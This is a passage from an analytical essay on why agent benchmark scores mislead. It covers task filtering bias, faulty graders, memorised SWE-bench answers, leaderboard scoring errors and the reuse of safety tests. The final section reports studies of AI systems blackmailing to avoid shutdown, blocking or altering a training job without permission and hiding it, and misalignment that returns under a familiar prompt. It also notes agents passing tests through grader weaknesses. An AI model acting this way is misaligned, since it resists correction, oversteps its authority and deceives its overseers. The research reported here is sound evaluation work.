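Other projects follow similar steps and reject most of the tasks they receive. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), which measures how much written guides called "skills" help agents, kept 87 of the 400 candidate tasks submitted by 142 contributors, or 22%. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) kept 98 of 647 tasks drawn from scientific research, or 15%.

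For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to upload finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers gave the projects verdicts like those of an academic conference, engineers turned the accepted ones into runnable tasks, and an expert committee made the final check. Of the 1,490 task instances, 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 still await the final check.

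With so many rejections, the sample depends heavily on what reviewers look for. SkillsBench's reviewers ran agents with and without the skills and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. In the published tasks, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain would probably have been smaller across all valid submissions, including those rejected for showing no difference. The filter wasn't strict, though, since skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

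### What contributors bring with them

People propose tasks from the work they know. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), native-speaker programmers wrote 300 tasks in ten languages, mostly from problems they had met themselves. One task is to fit Japanese log lines into a 40-column terminal, where some characters take up two columns and others none. English-speaking contributors would probably have thought of few of these tasks. The best of six models passed 63.1% of them, and the models ranked differently than on general coding benchmarks. But the programmers were also selected for their ability to challenge language models, so the scores don't represent everyday programming in those languages.

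The subjects a benchmark covers can determine which model ranks first. SuperGLUE, for example, is a language benchmark made of eight smaller ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that when 55 models were ranked on each of the 70 possible sets of four of these smaller benchmarks, six different models came first in at least one ranking.

The rewards for contributing may also make tasks more alike. Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* page offered two points for each accepted task and eligibility for co-authorship at six. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench call for tasks promised to list contributors in order of how many tasks they had placed. Both rules encourage people to write several tasks, and tasks by one person may share tools and tricks. If each contributor writes m tasks and an agent's results on them have correlation ρ, then n tasks are worth only about

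n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four tasks per contributor and a correlation of 0.3, the 74 tasks in version 3.0 would be worth about 39. These two values are only illustrative, and the real correlation seems to be unmeasured.

Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 also set the time and memory limits for their tasks, based on what they had needed themselves. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that some limits were too tight even for the reference solution. Limits can favour one agent over another. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness led the Terminus-2 harness by about 20 points at the standard time limits, but most of that lead disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long.

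Tasks based on public code or published papers also carry a risk of contamination. Open review adds to this risk by putting tasks and reference solutions online. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions were public.

Some contributors also have a stake in the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sponsor Terminal-Bench 3.0, which ranks their models. Scale AI is another sponsor, and Scale Labs reports that it contributed more launch tasks than any other organisation. Sponsorship doesn't show that anyone influenced the tasks. But a team that writes tasks and also enters agents knows its tasks and graders in detail, often before its rivals do. It may also test drafts with its own agent and unintentionally choose tasks that suit it.

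Suppose a team wrote 7 of a benchmark's 74 tasks, and its agent solves all seven but would solve only half of comparable tasks written by others. Including the team's own tasks then raises its score by 4.7 points. By comparison, the top two agents on Terminal-Bench 3.0 were 0.6 points apart at launch. This effect follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have measured it on an agent leaderboard. Maintainers could measure it by recording who wrote each task and rescoring every agent without its own team's tasks.

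### Keeping the tasks that models fail

A task that every agent solves doesn't help rank them, so maintainers look for difficult ones. The target in the call for Terminal-Bench 3.0 was for the best models to solve at most 30% of the tasks at release, and the leader at launch solved 34.4%. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a more direct filter. Its developers ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 599 candidate tasks, grouped into shared settings called worlds, and built the benchmark from the ten worlds where these models did worst.

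A simple example shows how such a filter can distort a ranking. Suppose a model's chance of solving a candidate task varies evenly from 0 to 1, so its true score on the candidates is 50%. The maintainers run it twice on every task and keep only the tasks it fails both times. A task that the model solves with probability p survives with probability (1 − p)², so a third of the candidates remain. On new runs of these tasks, the model's expected score is

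∫p(1 − p)² dp / ∫(1 − p)² dp = (1/12)/(1/3) = 25%,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

A second model with a true score of 50%, whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, still has an expected score of 50% on the kept tasks. The two models are equally good but appear 25 points apart. If the second model's true score were 40%, it would still lead by 15 points, and the filter would have reversed the ranking. Rerunning the first model on the kept tasks would not correct this, because it really is worse at those tasks than at the rest.

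Real models tend to find the same tasks hard, which softens the effect. Suppose the two equally good models have the same chance of success on a share ρ of the candidates and unrelated chances on the rest. The second model's expected score on the kept tasks is then 50 − 25ρ percent, so its false lead is

25(1 − ρ) points.

When ρ is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 5 points. Both models now score far below 50%, but the comparison is nearly fair. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified overlap heavily, so a filter based on one of them would probably lower the others' scores almost as much.

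Phang and colleagues measured this kind of bias on language benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They removed the questions that were easy for one model and ranked other models on the rest. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and the remaining questions could be especially hard for models built from the same base as the filtering model.

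Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters that use a panel of models. One such filter keeps a task if fewer than half of the panel solve it. A model's own result matters only when the other results leave the task at the threshold, where the filter keeps the task if the model fails it and removes the task if the model solves it. So if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model's influence on the filter can never raise its score.

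The penalty is smaller in larger panels. Li used stored answers to BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to compare each panel member's score on the tasks kept when it voted with its score on the tasks kept when an outside model voted in its place. Voting lowered a member's score by an average of 4.07 points in a panel of eight, but by only 0.39 in a panel of 96. Much of this penalty arose because Li scored members on the same answers that had determined their votes. When Li scored them on answers to a different version of the prompts, the penalty in a panel of eight was 1.24 points.

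Related models also scored slightly lower. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than they did with a more mixed panel.

These penalties seldom changed rankings convincingly. Li found no statistically established reversal between the full BigCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard, a released benchmark that uses the fewer-than-half rule. But on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, 36 pairs among 154 models clearly reversed. The model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2, the family that had held four of the eight votes in the filter. Human reviewers had also removed questions, so the panel may not be the only cause.

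The measured penalties are far smaller than the 25 points in the example, but they come from questions that a model answers in a single response. Agent benchmarks are more likely to filter tasks with two or three leading models, so each model's vote counts for more. In Li's data, the penalty on BigCodeBench was already about 8 or 9 points with a panel of four. No one has measured whether filtering has reversed the order of leading agents on any agent benchmark.

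Very hard tasks also reveal little about how agents differ when all of them fail. When Ndzomga tried to reproduce the rankings of full agent benchmarks using only some of their tasks, the hardest tasks gave a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for tasks of medium difficulty.

Harder tasks can separate agents that an older task set no longer distinguishes. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. If the maintainers had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5 to find hard tasks, part of the wider gap would come from that selection. The scores alone can't show whether this happened.

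### Repairs and removals after release

Results continue to shape the tasks after the leaderboard opens. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had passed human review, automated audits and tests for exploits, yet within months users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Version 2.1, which Buchanan led, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Of these, 16 had an instruction that didn't match the grader, 12 depended on software or web content that had since changed, and 8 had unsuitable resource limits or other problems with the environment. Some had more than one fault. In one task, the grader required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, a requirement missing from the instruction.

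Leaving such tasks alone would also bias the scores. As agents improve, they find valid solutions the grader's author didn't foresee, so a faulty grader can penalise better agents more than weaker ones. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were very similar (correlation 0.958), but some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points according to Terminal-Bench, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the repaired graders accepted solutions the old ones had rejected.

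The repairs can also introduce bias if maintainers inspect only the tasks that agents fail. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks correctly. The graders wrongly reject 10 of those solutions and wrongly accept 10 bad ones, so the agent still gets the correct score of 50%. Maintainers who inspect only the failures will fix the 10 false rejections but miss the 10 false passes, which raises the score to 60% although the agent is no better. If they inspect only one agent's failures, they may also miss tasks on which the grader rejects another agent's different but valid solution.

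Buchanan and colleagues took some precautions against this. They used software to check all 89 tasks against the same rubric, and maintainers reviewed every proposed change. Some repairs made graders stricter and lowered pass rates. But the evidence still included user reports and logs from leaderboard runs, and an agent's developer has more reason to report a false failure than a false pass.

Developers also took part in the repairs. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, had published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. In tests with longer time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT-5.4. But a competitor's model gained the most at the standard limits, so the results give no clear sign that the repairs favoured Z.ai.

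Nobody has measured how much this choice of tasks biased the scores. A fairer test would be to inspect tasks chosen at random, including those that agents pass. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 34 tasks from a draft of another benchmark, Harbor-Index. Their software flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of those. The reviewers also read the other 20 and found faults that the software missed, including a wrong reference answer.

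Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise the benchmark routinely. They use leaderboard runs to find faults, drop tasks that have become too easy and suggest new ones. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page lists 74 tasks in version 3.0 (July 2026) and 66 in version 4.0 (August). The maintainers removed the two tasks with public solutions, two that all the latest models solved five times out of five, two because of refusals, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

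Even a few removals can change a close ranking. Suppose two agents each solve 37 of 74 tasks, but one refuses two tasks that the other solves. Without those two tasks, the agent that refused them scores 37 of 72, or 51.4%, and the other scores 35 of 72, or 48.6%. Removing such tasks may be justified, but scores from different versions then measure performance on different task populations. Terminal-Bench therefore ties each leaderboard to a numbered version and reruns or regrades agents on the tasks that changed.

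### Why contributions are still worth having

A small team would have blind spots and would struggle to match the range of tasks that outsiders supply. Sun and colleagues divided professional computer work into 55 fields and found that 16 major earlier benchmarks together left 13 of the fields uncovered. Agents' Last Exam, built with help from more than 250 experts, has at least one task in every field. Contributors also know details that make a task realistic, such as which software an architect would use or which characters disrupt a Japanese terminal.

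Open projects also receive error reports, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench show, and new tasks from contributors. New tasks are the most direct protection against adaptive overfitting, and they can also renew a hidden set. Sun and colleagues have nearly seven private tasks for every public one, and they plan to gradually move private tasks into the public set and retire old public ones.

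## Telling overfitting from memorised answers and faulty tests

The right remedy for a misleading score depends on its cause. Fresh tasks expose an agent that its developers tuned to the old ones, but they don't fix a faulty grader, and fixing the grader doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. Memorised answers and lax tests raise a score while over-strict tests lower it, so large errors can cancel out and leave a plausible total. SWE-bench has the best-documented history of such problems.

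### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make the code checker Pylint read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that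 the issue didn't request. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain why progress had slowed near 81%.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

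A faulty test can help reveal a memorised answer. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a model can pass only by guessing the name or already knowing it. Contamination also helps a model most on these tasks, because a model that hasn't seen the answer will usually fail however well it programs.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in an audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks.

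Stricter tests can reveal the opposite error. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that adding them lowered agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 14.6 points. More difficult benchmarks can also have weak tests. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent originally scored only 45.9%, compared with 78.8% on Verified, the average drop was 16.5 points.

*What's in a Benchmark?* explains that in research on automatic program repair, an "overfitting patch" is a code change that passes the tests but is still wrong. An agent can produce one on its first attempt at a new task, with no feedback from earlier scores, so a high rate of overfitting patches isn't evidence of adaptive overfitting.

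### What models remember

To look for memorised solutions, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, its reference solution and 15 turns to find prompts that drew out details. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the exact fix when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5's prompts could have leaked the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

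In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had human questioners reveal each issue to a model a little at a time and record when it produced relevant details they hadn't yet mentioned. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed clear signs of leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

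The lower figure is better evidence of memorised answers. The 65% includes cases where a model identified only the right file or function, which it might do from general exposure to Django. Neither figure measures how much memorisation raised the score, because a model may reproduce a memorised fix that it could also have worked out.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated between the disguised names and the real ones so the original tests could still grade the result.

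| Model | Original project | All changes | Rewording only | Renaming only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 44.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made little difference and renaming made much more, so an evaluation that changes only the wording could miss most of the effect. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, although it submitted the same fix both times.

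The disguise may simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This check is limited, however, because a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, so the model was evidently relying on its familiarity with the older projects. Some of that familiarity is useful in practice, since a programmer who works on Django benefits from a model that knows Django well. The drop in score therefore reflects both memorised answers and real knowledge that may not carry over to other projects.

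### New tasks, old tasks

Developers can't have trained a model on tasks that didn't exist yet. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of such tasks. The software began with about 450,000 pull requests, kept those that resolved an issue and included tests, and worked out how to install each project. It then ran each task's tests before and after the human fix, as SWE-bench does. This produced 21,336 tasks, and the researchers selected 294 of them for a benchmark. They run each model five times with the same simple harness and mark results where a task is older than the model.

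All seven open models in the comparison did worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows four of them.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | −18.4 points |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | −13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | −2.0 |

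Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But the new tasks come from different projects, and nobody checked them individually. To judge whether a task's tests were fair, the researchers trained a model on human ratings, and it agreed with those ratings only 67% of the time. They accept that some tasks may be unclear or unsolvable, which would lower every score.

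Comparing models with each other removes much of this uncertainty. The March version of DeepSeek V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks should affect both versions about equally, so the contrast suggests that some of the gain was specific to SWE-bench. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 105 new tasks, and run-to-run variation alone gives the 0.6-point change a standard error of 1.7 points.

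The single harness makes models easier to compare, but the leaderboard can't show whether other teams' harnesses overfit. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that developers often tune harnesses on parts of SWE-bench. Someone would have to run those harnesses on the new tasks too to measure the effect.

The supply of new tasks has grown. Andriushchenko (2026) lists 860 Python tasks on the leaderboard as of June 2026, with more added each month. For *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues collected 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. They kept a task only if three language models all judged its description adequate and its tests gave the same results in three runs. Some faulty tasks still get through. *VERSE* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for 2 of 110 SWE-rebench tasks failed the tasks' own tests.

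### SWE-bench Pro and its unused holdout

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had divided this benchmark into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Results only |
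| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |

Deng and colleagues kept the third set private so that they could later test for overfitting to the public one. They built both sets in the same way from open-source projects with similar licences, so models are about as likely to have trained on the underlying code of either. If an agent did much better on the public tasks, the most likely causes would be tuning to those tasks or leaks of the tasks themselves.

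With sets of this size, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points for an agent that solves half the tasks. The true uncertainty would be larger because tasks from the same project are related, but the comparison could still detect serious overfitting.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, appears never to have published a score on the benchmark's held-out set. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs reserves the set for internal evaluation and future analysis, and says it will not publish the results on the public leaderboards.

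People have compared SWE-bench Pro with SWE-bench Verified. When Pro came out, the best models scored about 23% on its public set, while most leading models scored over 70% on Verified. Pro's tasks are harder, so this drop doesn't measure overfitting. On Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits from Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Pro's public set also covers four programming languages, while Verified uses only Python. An agent that had never seen either benchmark would probably do much worse on Pro.

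The commercial set is a closer comparison, but it has the same problem. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale presents the commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with.

Differences between models' gaps are again more informative, because harder code alone might be expected to affect two similarly ranked models about equally. According to figures that the coding-tools vendor Morph copied from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026, GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points on the commercial set and the similarly ranked Muse Spark 1.1 lost 10.0. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the tasks, this 5.7-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points and could easily be chance.

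The best public score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the public set and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

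The audit found faults that could inflate scores as well as faults that could lower them. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review by AI agents put this at 4.1%. The other broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. If no agent could pass those, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. The leader scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the missing details from nearby code, or it may have memorised the answers. OpenAI's earlier memory probe had also found contamination on Pro, though less often than on Verified, and it never recovered a complete fix.

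Agents can also exploit weaknesses in graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some passes weren't genuine solutions.

### When the grader doesn't run

A leaderboard can be wrong even when its tasks and grading rules are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), by recalculating results from their stored runs.

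HAL tested nine models on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. It used two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which was made for that benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's general-purpose harness. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness performs much worse than a specialised one.

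The real cause was how conversations ended. TAU-bench runs its grader only when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, so neither happened. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the missing half without rerunning any agent. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling. Among 27 individual runs, 48 of the 351 possible pairs changed order. Each model had only 40 to 82 Generalist conversations, so the new order for any single model is uncertain. However, the correction shifted results in Generalist's favour for all nine models.

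Liu found two more errors on HAL. The software counted the cost of some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 unaffected. This uneven error could change which agents appear to offer the best value. The stored logs also mixed the grader's actions with the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the full correct sequence of actions. Anyone who searched these logs for signs of memorised answers could have been misled.

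The order of models on the other leaderboard, τ²-bench, changed when maintainers updated the grading code and rescored old runs. One announced correction to its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A revision of the airline tasks changed the verdict on 77 of 800 conversations and reversed the order of two models. Liu also found that rescoring four files of telecom runs lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. The software had failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt its environment without the necessary tools, but it reported no error.

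HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but they haven't corrected the stored results. None of the errors involved tuning to the benchmark, and fresh tasks would not have revealed them. Generalist would have ended its conversations the same way on a hidden set, so its public and hidden scores would have been too low by about the same amount.

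### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Developers can catch some faults before they publish a benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. Checks include whether a reference solver succeeds, whether the agent can see the answers, and whether the environment resets between tasks.
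- Outcome validity: the grader should pass an agent only if it has completed the task. Checks depend on the type of grader, such as whether tests cover unusual inputs or whether a language model used as a judge agrees with people.
- Reporting: developers should disclose the limits they couldn't remove and explain how to interpret the scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write GPU kernels, incomplete tests overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the checklist helped the researchers reduce overestimation by 33 points.

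They also found that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on TAU-bench Airline, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these the grader passes any agent that leaves the database alone. Generalist gained 13 points in Liu's correction, but its score on tasks that required a change to the database rose only from 28% to 33%. Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome was an unchanged database. The correction treats the two harnesses equally, but it doesn't show that Generalist handled all of those conversations well.

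The checklist can't prevent adaptive overfitting, which begins only after a benchmark is released. It also wouldn't have caught the errors on HAL, which came from the connection between the harness and the grader.

### What each method can separate

The methods differ in which causes they can detect and which they confuse.

| Method | Adaptive overfitting | Memorised answers | Faulty grading |
|---|---|---|---|
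| Hidden tasks from the same source | Detects it | Detects only what leaked from the public tasks | Misses faults that both sets share |
| Newly collected tasks | Detects it, mixed with memory and difficulty | Detects them if the tasks are newer than the model | May add new faults |
| Disguised tasks | Detects only tricks tied to particular names or wording | Detects reliance on them, mixed with general familiarity | Misses it |
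| Memory probes | Miss it | Detect them, but not their effect on the score | Miss it |
| Review of tests and logs | Finds only obvious special cases | Sometimes finds signs | Detects it |
| A jump on one benchmark only | Possible cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |

A jump on only one benchmark is the easiest warning sign to spot, because it shows in published scores. It may also come from a change in how the organiser runs the test. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores for the same models improved significantly as a result. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

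A hidden set is the most direct test for adaptive overfitting, but it has to be large. In the industrial maintenance contest, Patel and colleagues attributed gaps between public and hidden scores to the teams' strategies, such as adding rules against made-up facts, but each set had only 11 scenarios, too few to support that explanation.

Changing one part of the agent at a time can further separate the causes. Memorised answers come with the model, while outside teams usually tune the harness. Suppose a tuned harness beats a plain one by 10 points on old tasks and by 4 on new tasks, with the same model in both. Both harnesses benefit from the model's memory and are affected by harder tasks, so the 6-point drop in the tuned harness's lead is mostly evidence of tuning to the old tasks. Harness-Delta Attribution also removes suspected shortcuts from the tuned harness.

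This comparison can still mislead, because a harness may help a model use what it remembers, and a company may have chosen the model itself by its benchmark scores. The comparison also needs many tasks. With 500 old and 500 new tasks, and harnesses that disagree on a fifth of them, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points. A difference of 6 points is just large enough to detect with that error, but the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified differ by much less.

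## What reuse does to safety scores

When developers overfit an agent to a coding benchmark, users get a less capable tool than the score suggests. Overfitting to a safety test can lead a company to release an agent that does harm. Whether overfitting makes an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is depends on what the test measures.

Some safety tests measure behaviour, such as how often an agent carries out a criminal request. If developers fix the failures that a public behaviour test exposes, the agent looks safer than it is. Other tests measure dangerous capability, such as whether an agent can break into a computer network. Tuning an agent to one of these tests makes it look more dangerous than it is, but without tuning, the test may understate what a determined user could make the agent do. A weak harness once hid most of GPT-4's programming ability, and a weak harness could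 also hide an agent's hacking skill.

Overestimating a dangerous capability may result in unnecessary safeguards or a delay, but underestimating it may lead a company to leave out safeguards it needs.

### Ten patched failures

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of situations. Its developers run a public test of 200 scenarios, find 10 failures and patch each one individually, for example by adding a line about that scenario to the prompt. They run the test again and find no failures.

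An agent with a failure rate of p passes n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If an agent passes all 200 scenarios in a benchmark, the limit is 1.5%.

The rule applies only to scenarios that had no influence on the agent. The developers wrote the patches for these scenarios, so the retest shows only that the patches work on them. The failure rate on fresh scenarios is still close to 5%. Testing another 200 fresh scenarios would reveal about ten more failures, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 28,500.

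Real patches often fix more than one scenario. Suppose that failures fall into distinct types and that each patch removes a whole type. The remaining failure rate is then the combined frequency of the types that the first test missed. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

remaining rate ≈ (types seen exactly once)/n.

If the ten failures were all of different types, the estimate is 10/200, or 5%, and the patches have made no visible difference. If they were of three types, seen five times, four times and once, the estimate is 1/200, or 0.5%.

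Developers need many fresh scenarios to confirm such an estimate. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 200 fresh scenarios in a row only 13% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, an agent would have to pass about 3,000 in a row. If the developers then patch the failures that the fresh scenarios expose, they need a new set.

### Training on scenarios like the test

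Anthropic researchers ran an experiment close to this example in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They studied "honeypot" tests, fictional dilemmas in which an agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of an assistant behaving well in them.

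Training on about 10,000 examples lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a held-out set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much safer in general.

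Unlike with the patched failures, the training dilemmas here only resembled the test, so the 1% rate might well hold on fresh dilemmas of the same kind. But the model did not improve in other kinds of situation, and a hidden set of similar honeypots might not have revealed that.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, achieved the same improvement on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment. That assessment is the better evidence, because the researchers had compared many datasets using the honeypot scores, which favours datasets that scored well by chance.

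Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honeypot training.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a chat model. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then gave almost no harmful answers on the standard test. When the researchers added a coding prompt that resembled the original training data, it again gave harmful answers to two of the eight test questions.

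New agent scenarios have also exposed new failures. On the Agentic Misalignment test, which includes threats to shut the agent down, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a misbehaviour score of zero. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tests these and other models in a new scenario, where an agent at an AI laboratory must run a training job it has objected to. Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the job without permission in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, and both told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them.

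These rates don't measure how much the older score understated the problem. Openly stopping a job is much milder than blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, which biases the rates upwards. They also refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still hide something in up to about 14% of runs of this scenario (95% upper confidence limit).

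### Public and hidden safety tests

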